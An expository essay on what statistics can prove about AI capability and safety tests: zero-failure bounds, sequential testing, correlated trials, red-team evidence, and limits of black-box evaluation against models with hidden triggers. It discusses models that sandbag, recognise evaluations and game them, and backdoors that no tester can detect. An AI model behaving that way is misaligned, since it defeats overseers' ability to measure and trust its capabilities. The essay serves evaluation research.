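# Formal analysis of AI evaluation protocols: what can be proven about the reliability of capability tests

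## What a capability test claims, and what a proof about it needs

A capability test, or evaluation, gives an artificial intelligence (AI) system a set of tasks so that people can conclude what the system can or cannot do. Companies that build large AI models run these tests before releasing a model because its abilities come from training rather than being designed one by one, and the developer often learns what the model can do only by trying it. Important decisions depend on the results, including whether to release the model. To analyse a test formally, researchers describe mathematically how the model behaves, where the tasks come from and who marks the answers, then prove what a given result does and does not establish.

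Suppose a developer wants to claim that a new model completes a certain dangerous task, such as breaking into a well-defended company server, less than 1% of the time. If p is the probability that one attempt succeeds in deployment, meaning real use of the model after the test, the claim is p < 0.01. The evaluator is whoever runs the test and draws the conclusion, often the developer itself. The evaluator cannot observe p, only attempts made under test conditions, and the difficulty is in inferring p from those attempts.

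### The four parts of a protocol

An evaluation protocol is the whole procedure that leads from a model to a decision, and it has four parts: tasks, elicitation, a grader and a decision rule. The tasks here might be 100 attempts on practice servers. Elicitation is the prompting, tools or extra training that the evaluator uses to bring out the model's best performance. The grader, which can be a program, another model or a person, decides whether each attempt succeeded. On a practice server, it could be a script that checks whether the model has copied a secret file. The decision rule turns the grades into an action, such as "release the model if none of the 100 attempts succeeds".

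Developers' safety policies supply the decision rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework, pairs capability thresholds with protections. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic's planned protections include classifiers that guard against dangerous use, access controls and tighter security. OpenAI's counterpart is the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI judges a model's risk unacceptable, it delays deployment or adds safeguards until the risk falls, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

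A proof needs a precisely stated decision rule, and AI companies' rules for capability thresholds mostly aren't precise enough. Anthropic says in its policy that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. Its threshold for automated AI research covers, among other things, a doubling in the pace of AI progress that the company observes *or expects*. In November 2026 Anthropic determined that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this decision on what it expected from future models, not on anything it had observed in current ones. No theorem about test scores applies to a decision of that kind. The rules also change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was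 rewriting its framework after a model named Astra had come near the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The formal results therefore apply only to cases in which a score settles the matter or at least ought to change someone's confidence.

### Why success and failure are not symmetrical

Tests are much better at providing lower bounds on a model's capability (it can do at least this much) than upper bounds (it can do no more than this).

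If a model breaks into a practice server, it can break into that server. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call such a result conclusive, and they are right if the grader is sound. But it proves less than it seems to. They point out that a score of 60% on a standard set of cybersecurity questions predicts a similar score on other questions from that set, but attackers do not take their problems from a standard set. A lookup table containing only the answers to the test questions would get full marks without being able to answer any other question.

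For the developer in the example, one success would refute the claim that the model cannot do the task, but not the claim that it succeeds less than 1% of the time. A model with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

A null result means that the dangerous ability never appeared during the test. A hundred failures are equally consistent with a model that cannot do the task and one that could do it with a better prompt, a debugging tool or a week of extra training. Barnett and Thiergart give an example that is now dated but still illustrates the problem. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (flaws that let an attacker write past the end of a program's allotted memory). Project Naptime then gave the same model new scaffolding, which is software that provides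 a model with tools and returns their results. The figure rose to 71% on a single attempt and to 100% with several. Treating the original 5% as an upper bound would have understated the model's success rate by a factor of at least 14.

Anthropic (2026) conceded in the October 2024 entry of its policy change log that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. But it judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low.

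An upper bound on capability therefore requires two premises. The first is that the model failed, which the evaluator observes. The second is that *if the model could do the task, it would have succeeded in this test*. Further failures of the same kind do not support the second premise.

The asymmetry shows in how companies word their decisions. In August 2026 OpenAI had no upper bound on Astra's capability, so it tightened its controls on the model, saying it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level. By 1 September it had more evidence, and in *Path to Astra* it concluded that the model does meet the threshold, which is a lower-bound claim. Anthropic determined in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for AI research, but added that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and rested on assessments "more subjective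 than we would like".

### The case for declaring assumptions

If every upper bound needs an added premise, someone should be required to state it. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) bases a proposal for regulators on this idea and names three premises behind the usual test of an existing model.

Threat modelling must be comprehensive, meaning that the evaluator has considered every route by which the model could cause harm, including routes that only the model might notice. Success at the proxy tasks must be *necessary* for success at the dangerous task they stand for. If the model in the running example could instead talk an employee into giving up a password, its failures on practice servers would give no evidence about p. Elicitation must also be adequate.

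How much elicitation is adequate depends on whether the concern is misuse by people or harm the model might cause by itself. For misuse, the evaluator only has to get more out of the model than an attacker could. A developer can create this advantage by giving its testers a version without safety training, or the right to train the model further, while giving the public only monitored access. The advantage disappears if somebody steals or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. To assess harm the model might cause by itself, the evaluator has to come close to the limit of the model's abilities, and Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify a claim to have done so.

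Claims about future models need further assumptions. Developers look for precursor capabilities, which are expected to appear before the dangerous ones, and plan to stop in time once they see them. This works only if the precursors do come first and the gap is long enough for a scheduled test to fall within it. There is some reason to doubt this. In its log for October 2024, Anthropic reported that its techniques could not give confident predictions of a sixfold safety margin in scale, which an earlier version of its policy had mentioned.

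Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish the full list of assumptions, with a justification for each, for outside experts to review. Regulators could then halt development if a test reveals unacceptable danger or if the justifications fall short. For high-risk systems, they want the assumptions to hold with very high probability. They acknowledge that several assumptions cannot meet that standard today, so applying the rule strictly would stop high-risk development now. Whether that counts for or against the proposal depends on how large one thinks the danger is, which neither paper tries to settle.

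They write that a failure to elicit a capability is not "on its own" strong evidence of its absence. That is true, but one can still think they undersell the null result, because some null results are stronger evidence than others. An afternoon of casual prompting would quite likely miss a capability that a model has. Months of work by a strong team allowed to retrain the model would be much less likely to miss it, so a null result from that team is better evidence of absence, though neither result is a proof.

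Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) declares some of its premises by setting out the company's case on misaligned models as a series of numbered claims, including "Threat modeling is sufficient" and that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Among the limitations, it lists that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Declaring a premise makes it easier to criticise, but its justification still has to withstand that criticism.

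### Six assumptions that a proof can use

Mathematical treatments need more precise premises. A clean run of attempts, however long, supports p < 0.01 only if roughly the following conditions hold.

- The attempts are independent of one another and representative of those that will occur in deployment. A hundred near-copies of one practice server amount to little more than a single attempt.
- The model has no hidden trigger, a kind of input on which it behaves differently from how it behaves elsewhere.
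- The model makes its full effort. Sandbagging, which means performing below one's ability on purpose or as if on purpose, would violate this.
- The test looks like deployment from the model's side, so that evaluation awareness (a model's ability to tell that it is in a test) gives it nothing to act on.
- The grader is sound, and does not mark a successful break-in as a failure.
- The developer does not game the test, whether by training for its particular tasks or by repeating it until a good result turns up.

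The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and temporarily switched the car into a low-emission mode. Even with perfectly accurate instruments, the conclusion about emissions on the road could be false, and repeating the test on the same stand would have produced more clean readings. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses the case to point out that its argument about AI requires only a system that behaves *as if* it reasoned about the test, not one with desires or consciousness. In the Volkswagen case, people had put the software in the cars, so the manufacturer was gaming the test as well. Anthropic already acknowledges that its own models might detect tests. When discussing misaligned models in its policy, it says it can give no guarantees about a technology that "may increasingly have the ability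 to detect and manipulate testing".

### Odds, likelihood ratios and distance

Prior odds are the ratio of one hypothesis's probability to another's before the test. An evaluator who gives a 20% probability to "the model is dangerous" and 80% to "it is not" has prior odds of 1 to 4 that the model is dangerous.

The likelihood ratio states how much more probable a result is under one hypothesis than under the other, and it multiplies the prior odds:

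odds after the test = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a dangerous model succeeds in 5% of attempts and a harmless one in 0.5%. The probability of 100 straight failures is then 0.95¹⁰⁰, about 0.6%, if the model is dangerous and 0.995¹⁰⁰, about 61%, if it is harmless. The ratio is roughly 1 to 102, so prior odds of 1 to 4 that the model is dangerous fall to about 1 to 410.

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If a tenth of real attempts involve a kind of server that the test left out, and the rest have the same distribution as the test, the distance between test and deployment is 0.1.

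If the model behaves the same way on the same input, its success rate in deployment exceeds its rate in the test by at most this distance. With a distance of 0.1, a model that succeeds 0.5% of the time in the test could, in the worst case, succeed just over 10% of the time in use, because it might break into every server that the test left out. This bound supports the developer's "less than 1%" only if the distance is below 0.005, and it is hard to see how anyone would show that the test matches the behaviour of millions of strangers that closely.

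The distance also limits evaluation awareness. If test and deployment are equally likely beforehand, a model that sees one input can guess which of them it is in with an accuracy of at most one half plus half the distance, which is 55% here.

### What a theorem can and cannot supply

Kovařík and colleagues give the example of a company that runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests. The company starts with even odds that the assistant is misaligned, which here means that it prefers to write insecure code, and releases it only if the tests detect no insecure code. If a misaligned assistant has a fixed 1% chance of writing insecure code on each task, independently of the others, and an aligned one never writes any, then after 1,000 clean tests the odds of misalignment are 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1, less than 1 in 20,000.

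The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on the fixed 1%. If a misaligned assistant instead shows the Volkswagen behaviour, it recognises and passes every test, so a clean record is as probable under misalignment as under alignment. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the odds are still even after 1,000 clean results.

Both calculations are valid and start from the same data. An aligned assistant and one that recognises tests would both produce the clean record, so the choice between the calculations has to rest on something else. Theorems about tests have the same limitation in general. Each has the form "if the model, the tasks and the grader behave like this, then the result supports that conclusion to this degree". Such a theorem can establish how many attempts are enough, or that no test of a certain kind could ever work, but it contains no evidence that a real model satisfies the "if".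 Kovařík and colleagues call their own models basic illustrations rather than accurate descriptions of reality, and defend them by arguing that unrealistic assumptions are easier to recognise when they are explicit. Evidence about whether the assumptions hold has to come from measurements on real systems, such as how often a model recognises a test, or how much its score rises when a better team tries to elicit the same ability.

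## What a test proves when nothing dangerous shows up

Suppose all six assumptions behind a clean run hold, so that only chance affects the results. Each attempt on a practice server succeeds with a fixed probability p, and n attempts in a row have failed. Even then, a null result proves less than one might expect, and we can calculate exactly how much with simple arithmetic.

### The zero-failure bound

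If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p makes a clean run unlikely, so a clean run counts against large values of p. The usual convention is to reject every value of p under which a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

95% upper bound on p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

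Taking logarithms turns the equation into n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

The developer's 100 clean attempts give an upper bound of 2.95%, which is too high to support the claim that the model succeeds less than 1% of the time. For that claim, n has to be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, or 298.07, so the developer needs 299 clean attempts. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956, since every tenfold reduction in the rate requires about ten times as many attempts. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 matters for a popular product, because a system that receives a million such requests could comply with a hundred of them.

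The 95% describes the test procedure, which would produce 299 clean attempts in a row only about 5% of the time if the true rate were 1%. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%, because that probability also depends on what the evaluator believed beforehand. If an evaluator initially gives a 90% probability to a rate of 1% and a 10% probability to a rate of zero, then after 299 clean attempts the probability of a 1% rate falls to about 31%, still well above 5%.

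### Eight test suites measured against the bound

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to eight widely used test suites. Red-teaming means attacking a model to make it produce harmful output. Kaur claims no new mathematics and traces the bound to a 1983 medical article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. She argues that safety benchmarks establish some claims well and others not at all, disputing the growing view that they are close to worthless.

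For five of the suites, the formulas give these figures:

| Suite | Prompts | 95% upper bound after a clean run | Chance of a clean run if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.19% | 78% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% | 73% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 67% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 59% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% |

Kaur calls the last column the probability of false certification. At a true rate of 1%, this probability is below 5% for seven of the eight suites. At a true rate of 0.1%, it is above 5% for all eight, because getting it below 5% would take 2,995 prompts and the largest suite has 2,100.

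She also asked whether the suites could detect an improvement. If one model produces harmful output 1% of the time and its successor 0.5%, a comparison would detect the difference only 23% of the time on AdvBench and 59% of the time on SafetyBench. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. A suite that is big enough to bound one model's harm rate may still be much too small to show that the next model is better.

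Calling this an audit is generous, because it takes only the number of prompts from each suite and applies the same assumed harm rates to all eight. Two of the suites do not measure harmful output. XSTest measures how often a model needlessly refuses safe prompts, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Kaur acknowledges this, but defends putting all the suites on one scale because people cite them for the same kind of deployment claim. The table is best read as showing what a suite of each size could show if it measured harmful output.

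### How far a null result moves the odds

Kaur's two theorems are about belief, so they use the likelihood ratio. She compares a model with an elevated harm rate p and one with an acceptable rate rp, where r is a fraction. Her usual choice is r = 0.5, because she finds that safety reports most often claim a reduction of half. The likelihood ratio of n clean trials is then

[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ

With AdvBench's 520 prompts, p = 0.1% and r = 0.5, the ratio is 0.77. An evaluator who initially gave the elevated rate a 50% probability would lower that to about 44% after seeing no failures on these harmful requests.

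If τ is the ratio the evaluator wants to reach (0.1 for a tenfold shift in the odds), the formula gives the number of trials as approximately

n ≈ −ln τ / (p(1 − r))

In the first theorem, this is good news. At a harm rate of 1%, shifting the odds twofold takes 138 clean trials, tenfold takes 458 and a hundredfold takes 915, all of which are feasible. The second theorem fixes the largest feasible number of trials, N, and solves for the harm rate. Below a rate of about −ln τ / (N(1 − r)), no clean run of N trials or fewer can shift the odds as far as the evaluator wants. With N at 100,000, that boundary is about 1.4 in 100,000 for a twofold shift and about 4.6 in 100,000 for a tenfold shift.

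She concludes that if a catastrophic category, such as help with biological weapons, falls below this line, people should stop asking for larger benchmarks for that category and rely on other kinds of evidence. She does not say that any such category falls below it, since nobody has measured the rates well.

The second theorem's impossibility result is about telling a rate from half that rate, which is harder than showing that the rate is below a fixed threshold. After 100,000 trials with no failures, the zero-failure bound rules out every rate above 3 in 100,000 at the 5% level. With the same number of trials and the same tolerance (τ = 0.05), a rate can be told from its half only if it is above 6 in 100,000, so for a given rate this takes about twice as many trials. A company has to make this harder distinction to claim that its new model halves the risk, but not to claim that the risk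 is below its limit.

Even with this correction, very rare harms remain hard to rule out by testing. The number of trials needed grows as 1/p under either claim, and bounding a rate below one in a million takes about three million clean trials.

The choice of one half also creates a problem for how she sets τ, which she bases on how bad the regulator considers each kind of error. If a regulator considers an unsafe deployment a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts from even odds, then τ should be 0.01. That requires 915 clean trials for an unsafe rate of 1% and 92,097 for a rate of 1 in 10,000. But if harm is proportional to the rate, deploying the "acceptable" model is half as bad as deploying the unsafe one, which makes it as bad as fifty unnecessary delays, and it is hard to see why the regulator would accept that. Such a regulator should compare the unsafe rate with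 a rate far below half of it, which would reduce the 915 trials towards 459.

### One harmful output against none

A single observed failure might seem to outweigh any number of passes. Kaur shows that this depends on the rate under discussion. One harmful output in n trials has the likelihood ratio

(1/r) × [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ⁻¹

The first factor, which is 2 when r is one half, comes from the harmful output, and the rest comes from the clean trials around it. For that r, 520 trials and p = 0.1%, a run with one harmful output multiplies the odds by 1.54, while a fully clean run would divide them by 1.30. The two results are equally strong evidence when p is about ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r)), or 1.33 in 1,000 here. Above that rate, the clean run is stronger evidence.

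She calculates that at an elevated rate of 1%, a clean run carries 1.4 times the evidence of one harmful output. That is correct but easy to misunderstand, because at 1% both results favour the safer hypothesis. In 520 trials, we would expect about five harmful outputs at the elevated rate and between two and three at the acceptable rate, so seeing only one is reassuring. One harmful output stops being evidence of danger when the elevated rate reaches 2.67 in 1,000, twice the crossing rate. A clean run therefore outweighs a harmful output that is evidence of danger only when the elevated rate is between 1.33 and 2.67 in 1,000.

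If the grader is sound, a reproduced success shows that a model *can* do a task. But it is only weak evidence about whether the model's success rate is a given value or half that value, because both rates allow for failures.

### Putting the burden of proof on the negative claim

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi have the evaluator set a safety threshold p₀ and start from the hypothesis that the model shows the capability at a rate of p₀ or higher. The evaluator declares the capability absent only if the results reject that hypothesis. The test is one-sided because only a rate that is too high matters. Researchers usually start from the opposite hypothesis, that there is no effect, so a small study that finds nothing looks like good news.

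With no successes, this reduces to the zero-failure bound. The general version also covers tests with some successes. At a threshold of 1%, a test with one success can still support the negative claim if it has at least 473 trials, and a test with two needs at least 628.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive power curves, which here show how often a good model passes. In the 299-trial test, which allows no successes, a model with a true rate of 0.5% passes only 22% of the time, even though its rate is half the 1% limit. Even a model at 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, fails about one time in four. A test of only 100 attempts can never support a claim of "less than 1%", even if none succeed.

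They apply their tools to published data and report that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings are underpowered at the thresholds that the accompanying policy claims imply. Because the policies only imply these thresholds, the verdict depends partly on how one turns a policy's wording into a number. A developer could avoid the dispute by stating the number in advance.

Evaluators usually test for several dangerous capabilities. If a model exceeds the threshold on ten of them and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it, the chance of at least one false clearance can approach 40%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer two standard corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of capabilities. With ten capabilities, each test may wrongly clear the model 0.5% of the time, which raises the number of clean trials required at a 1% threshold from 299 to 528.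 The Simes correction is less strict. It ranks the results from strongest to weakest and applies a 0.5% limit to the strongest, 1% to the next, and so on.

A developer that releases a model only when all ten tests come out clean needs no correction, because a model with even one capability at the 1% threshold would fail that capability's test 95% of the time, whatever the other nine showed. The developer does need a correction if it publishes a separate claim that each of the ten capabilities is absent and wants all ten claims to be right.

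The same correction can cause problems in experiments where the null hypothesis is "no effect". In studies that measure how much a model helps people carry out harmful tasks, a stricter threshold makes real help harder to detect, and Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that Bonferroni's correction can hide real risks. They recommend that such studies have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. When a study finds no significant difference, they recommend an equivalence test to check whether the data show that the effect lies within a range agreed in advance as harmless.

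### Stopping as soon as the evidence suffices

A test with a fixed number of trials wastes effort when the answer is clear early. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, developed for industrial quality control, updates the likelihood ratio after every trial and stops once the ratio favors one of two candidate rates strongly enough. If the dangerous rate is 1%, the acceptable rate is 0.1%, and the evaluator tolerates a 5% chance of either mistake, the evaluator can stop and accept the lower rate after 326 trials with no dangerous behavior.

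1. The evaluator sets the likelihood ratio (dangerous over acceptable) to 1.
2. After each failed attack, the evaluator multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991.
3. After each successful attack, the evaluator multiplies it by 0.01/0.001, or 10.
4. If the ratio has fallen to 1/20 or less, the evaluator stops and clears the model. If it has reached 20 or more, the evaluator stops and rejects it. Otherwise the evaluator runs another trial.

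The guarantee has a short proof. Any sequence of results that clears the model is at least 20 times as probable at the acceptable rate as at the dangerous one. Adding up the probabilities of all such sequences shows that a dangerous model's chance of being cleared is at most one twentieth of an acceptable model's. Since an acceptable model's chance can't exceed 100%, a dangerous model's is at most 5%. The same argument in reverse limits the chance of failing an acceptable model.

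If no attack succeeds, the sequential test clears the model after 332 trials. One success postpones clearance to trial 587, and the test rejects the model if two attacks succeed within the first 179 trials. A fixed-length test with the same two guarantees needs 628 trials and allows up to two successes. If the true success rate is 0.1%, the sequential test takes about 420 trials on average, a third fewer than the fixed-length test. This is consistent with Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, whose sequential test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. However, an unlucky run can last well beyond 628 trials.

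However, no stopping rule can clear a model in fewer than 299 trials, even if none of them shows a dangerous result, because any rule that did would also clear a model with a 1% rate of such results more than 5% of the time. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general limit of this kind for organisations that want to change an AI agent already in use. It gives a lower bound on the number of independent runs needed to certify a level of harm, and tests that approach that bound asymptotically.

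Stopping early without adjusting the thresholds raises the chance of clearing a model that should fail. Suppose an evaluator plans 299 trials, sees one success, extends the test to 473, sees another and extends it to 628, each time applying the rule for a fixed test of that length. Each rule alone has a 5% error rate, but using all three this way clears a model with a 1% success rate about 9% of the time.

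Other researchers use sequential methods on ordinary benchmarks, where the aim is to estimate a score. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, build confidence sequences, which are intervals that stay valid however often the evaluator checks them. They use earlier models' results to choose the questions that will narrow the interval fastest. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) reports 80% less computation on a public leaderboard for models that handle images and text, with an interval 2.5 percentage points wide. That precision is fine for ranking models but not for deciding whether a rate is below 1%.

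### When 300 trials are really 30

All these numbers are valid only if the trials are independent, and in test suites they seldom are. Test developers tend to write a modest number of templates and then vary the wording. If a model refuses one version of a request, it will probably refuse the next.

The standard correction divides n by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each family and ρ is the correlation between trials in the same family. Suppose the developer runs 300 attempts on 30 server designs, with ten variants of each. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 and the effective number of trials is about 158. If ρ is 0.5, the effective number is about 55. If all variants of a design always give the same result, ρ is 1, the effective number is 30, and the upper bound after a clean run rises from 1% to 9.5%.

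Kaur warns that putting the effective number straight into the zero-failure formula is only a shortcut. With ρ at 0.1, it gives an upper bound of 1.9%, while a beta-binomial model, which lets each server design have its own success rate, gives 1.4%. Either way, the developer can no longer claim "less than 1%". In the beta-binomial model, a system with an average success rate of 1% would have no successes in 300 attempts 12% of the time. The US standards agency NIST has tested related models, which allow questions to differ in difficulty, on benchmark results. It found that they estimate uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods but rest on more assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check.

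Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal on four of 328 held-out prompts. If each prompt counts as one trial, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not report how many of the responses were harmful. For one of the four prompts, about half of the responses were, so responses to the same prompt were clearly not independent. As Kaur points out, users receive individual responses, and the rate per response cannot be calculated from the card. Across nine public disclosures by AI companies, she found only one measure of harm with both an exact count of harmful results and an exact number of trials. None of the disclosures reported how strongly the trials were correlated.

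### Why a good procedure needs few trials

A test suite sends fixed prompts and waits for something rare. A skilled attacker adapts, and might break an unsafe model most of the time. Kaur extends her formula to this case by replacing the harm rates with two properties of the procedure: q₁, the probability that it elicits harm from an unsafe model, and q₀, the probability that it does so from an acceptable one. A null result in n independent runs then has the likelihood ratio

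[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, one failed campaign gives a likelihood ratio of 1/9, two give 1/81, and three give 1/729. Fixed prompts that elicit harm at rates of 0.1% and 0.05% under the same two hypotheses need about 4,400 clean trials to reach 1/9.

The attack success rate, which red-teaming reports usually quote, measures only how often the procedure works, and an evaluator can learn little from it alone. Suppose another procedure also succeeds against 90% of unsafe models, but against 85% of acceptable ones. Five failed campaigns would then give a ratio of 0.13, which is slightly weaker evidence than one failed campaign by the first procedure. If both rates were 90%, a null result would provide no evidence, however many times the evaluator repeated it. These figures are invented to show how the formula behaves, and Kaur does not offer them as estimates for any real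 procedure.

An expert who sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the last reply, has run one trial. An independent repetition starts over with a different operator or random seed and carries nothing over. Counting each message as a separate trial would overstate n a hundredfold.

Evidence of this kind depends on knowing q₁ and q₀. To measure q₁, the evaluator needs a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed against them. The measurement also has sampling error. If the procedure works in nine out of ten campaigns against the reference model, the 95% lower bound on q₁ is only 61%. Using that bound, with q₀ still at 10%, the ratio for one failed campaign is about 0.44 instead of 0.11, and the evaluator needs three failed campaigns instead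 of two to get below 0.1.

The rate q₀ is harder to measure because doing so requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable. If the model under test recognises the evaluation but the reference model does not, the measured q₁ is too high and the null result is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

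## A model that is dangerous only on rare inputs

The zero-failure bound limits how often a model does harm on inputs like those in the test, but users may send different ones. If a model misbehaves only on prompts that users send often and the test almost never includes, it will probably show no failures in the test. The model will then be dangerous in use even though the bound is correct for inputs like those in the test.

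*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates how wrong an evaluator can be in this situation. One example is a self-driving car tested on roads with hardly any snow and then sold in a snowy region. Another is a language model whose test set contains few toxic messages, although some users send almost only toxic ones.

### Two models that answer alike

Let ε be the probability that a test input contains the model's trigger, and δ the probability that a deployment input does. The worrying case is a δ much larger than ε. Each answer has a loss between 0 (harmless) and 1 (as harmful as possible). If the average loss is ℓ₁ on triggers and ℓ₀ on everything else, then

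deployment risk = δℓ₁ + (1 − δ)ℓ₀

A safe model has an average loss of ℓ₀ on all inputs. Its deployment risk therefore differs from the unsafe model's by δL, where L is the gap between ℓ₁ and ℓ₀.

Srivastava assumes that on every input without the trigger, the unsafe model's answers have exactly the same distribution as the safe model's, so they give an evaluator no hint that the model is unsafe. This is a strong assumption, and most of the results depend on it.

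If ε = 1 in 10,000, δ = 0.5, L = 1 and ℓ₀ = 0, the safe model never does harm and the unsafe one does harm in half of its uses. The total variation distance between test inputs and deployment inputs is at least δ − ε, or just under 0.5, and a distance that large already allows such a gap in harm. Srivastava also proves that no analysis of the test results can overcome this problem.

### The proof for random testing

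The evaluator receives either the safe model or the unsafe one, chosen by a fair coin toss. The evaluator then draws m random test inputs, reads the model's answers and estimates the deployment risk.

1. A single test input contains the trigger with probability at most ε. If it doesn't, both models answer alike.
2. All m inputs miss the trigger with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵐ. When they do, the answers carry no information about which model produced them. The total variation distance between the results that the two models would give is therefore at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ.
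3. Any estimate of the risk can serve as a guess about the coin. An estimate below the midpoint between the two possible risks counts as "safe", and any other counts as "unsafe". Even the best possible guess is wrong with probability ½ × (1 − distance), which is at least ½(1 − ε)ᵐ.
4. The two risks are δL apart, so an estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint is off by at least δL/2.

Multiplying the size of the mistake by its probability gives

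expected error ≥ (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

This error is an average over the coin toss, so the expected error for at least one of the two models must be this large or larger. The result holds for every method of turning answers into an estimate.

With 1,000 test inputs, (1 − ε)ᵐ is about 0.905 and the bound is about 0.11, on a scale where the truth is either 0 or 0.5. The bound also understates the evaluator's error. Even if the evaluator knows ε and δ and can recognise a trigger on sight, the best strategy is to report 0.5 after seeing a trigger and about 0.24 otherwise, which gives an expected error of about 0.24 for either model. An evaluator who ran no tests could report 0.25 and be off by 0.25, so the 1,000 queries reduce the expected error by only about 0.01.

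A thousand clean answers multiply the odds that the model is unsafe by a likelihood ratio of 0.905, so an evaluator who started with a 20% probability that it is unsafe ends at about 18%.

If 1 in 10,000 queries contains a trigger, a tester needs 10,000 queries on average to meet the first one. A 95% chance of meeting at least one takes 29,956 queries, which is also the zero-failure figure for that rate. After that many queries, the lower bound on the error has dropped to about 0.006.

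All of this assumes that the evaluator keeps drawing from the same pool of inputs. An evaluator who thinks of snow can test the car in snow. If one test input in 100 contained the trigger, 299 queries would be enough to include it at least once with 95% probability. In the paper's two everyday examples, it is therefore better to change the mix of inputs, which takes much less work than running thirty thousand queries from the wrong mix. *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem for eval realism* argues that some differences between testing and deployment are harder to remove, because a test should be safe to run and deployment may not be safe.

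### When the evaluator chooses each question

Skilled red-teamers adapt their questions as they go, so one would like a bound that covers them too. For an evaluator who may choose any input at any point, Srivastava proves

expected error ≥ (εL/4)(1 − mε)

The first factor now contains ε instead of δ. With the same numbers, the bound is 0.0000225, about 5,000 times smaller than the bound for random testing. An error of that size is too small to justify delaying a release.

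To prove it, Srivastava places the triggers at random among all possible inputs. Each new input then has probability ε of being a trigger, whatever the evaluator has learned from earlier answers. Cleverly chosen questions therefore do no better than arbitrary ones, at least when the triggers have no pattern, and the chance that m questions include a trigger is at most mε, which is 10% here.

But users' inputs come from the same scattered set, so on average only a fraction ε of them are triggers. This reduces δ to ε and the unsafe model's expected risk from 0.5 to 0.0001. An evaluator who skipped the test and reported a risk of zero would be off by 0.0001 on average. Srivastava acknowledges in a remark that scattering triggers cannot make them much more common in deployment than in the test.

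In the abstract on the paper's listing page, Srivastava claims an adaptive bound of δL/16, which would be about 0.03 for these numbers. That is some 1,400 times the bound proved in the paper's text, so quoting the listing page would overstate the result.

To see why the large gap disappears, suppose that half of users' inputs are triggers and that the evaluator can send the model any input. Five typical user inputs would all miss the trigger with probability 1/32, so an evaluator who had five would find the problem 97% of the time. The trigger can stay hidden only if the evaluator cannot produce inputs like the users' own, which means that the users, or someone who supplies their inputs, must have information that the evaluator lacks.

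That information can be ordinary. Before a release, nobody knows exactly what people will ask the model a year later. The developer may also change the model after the test. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* separately proves that passing a fixed set of queries cannot guarantee good behaviour after an update, because models with very many parameters can give the same answers today and still respond differently to further training.

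### When the missing information is a secret

Srivastava's cryptographic theorem covers the case in which someone deliberately keeps the information from the evaluator. It rests on a standard but unproven cryptographic assumption that some problems are easy for whoever holds a secret key and infeasible for everyone else. Under that assumption, there are unsafe models for which *every* deployment input is a trigger, but which no evaluator who sees only inputs and outputs can tell from a safe model noticeably better than by tossing a coin. This holds for any number of queries that a computer could feasibly process.

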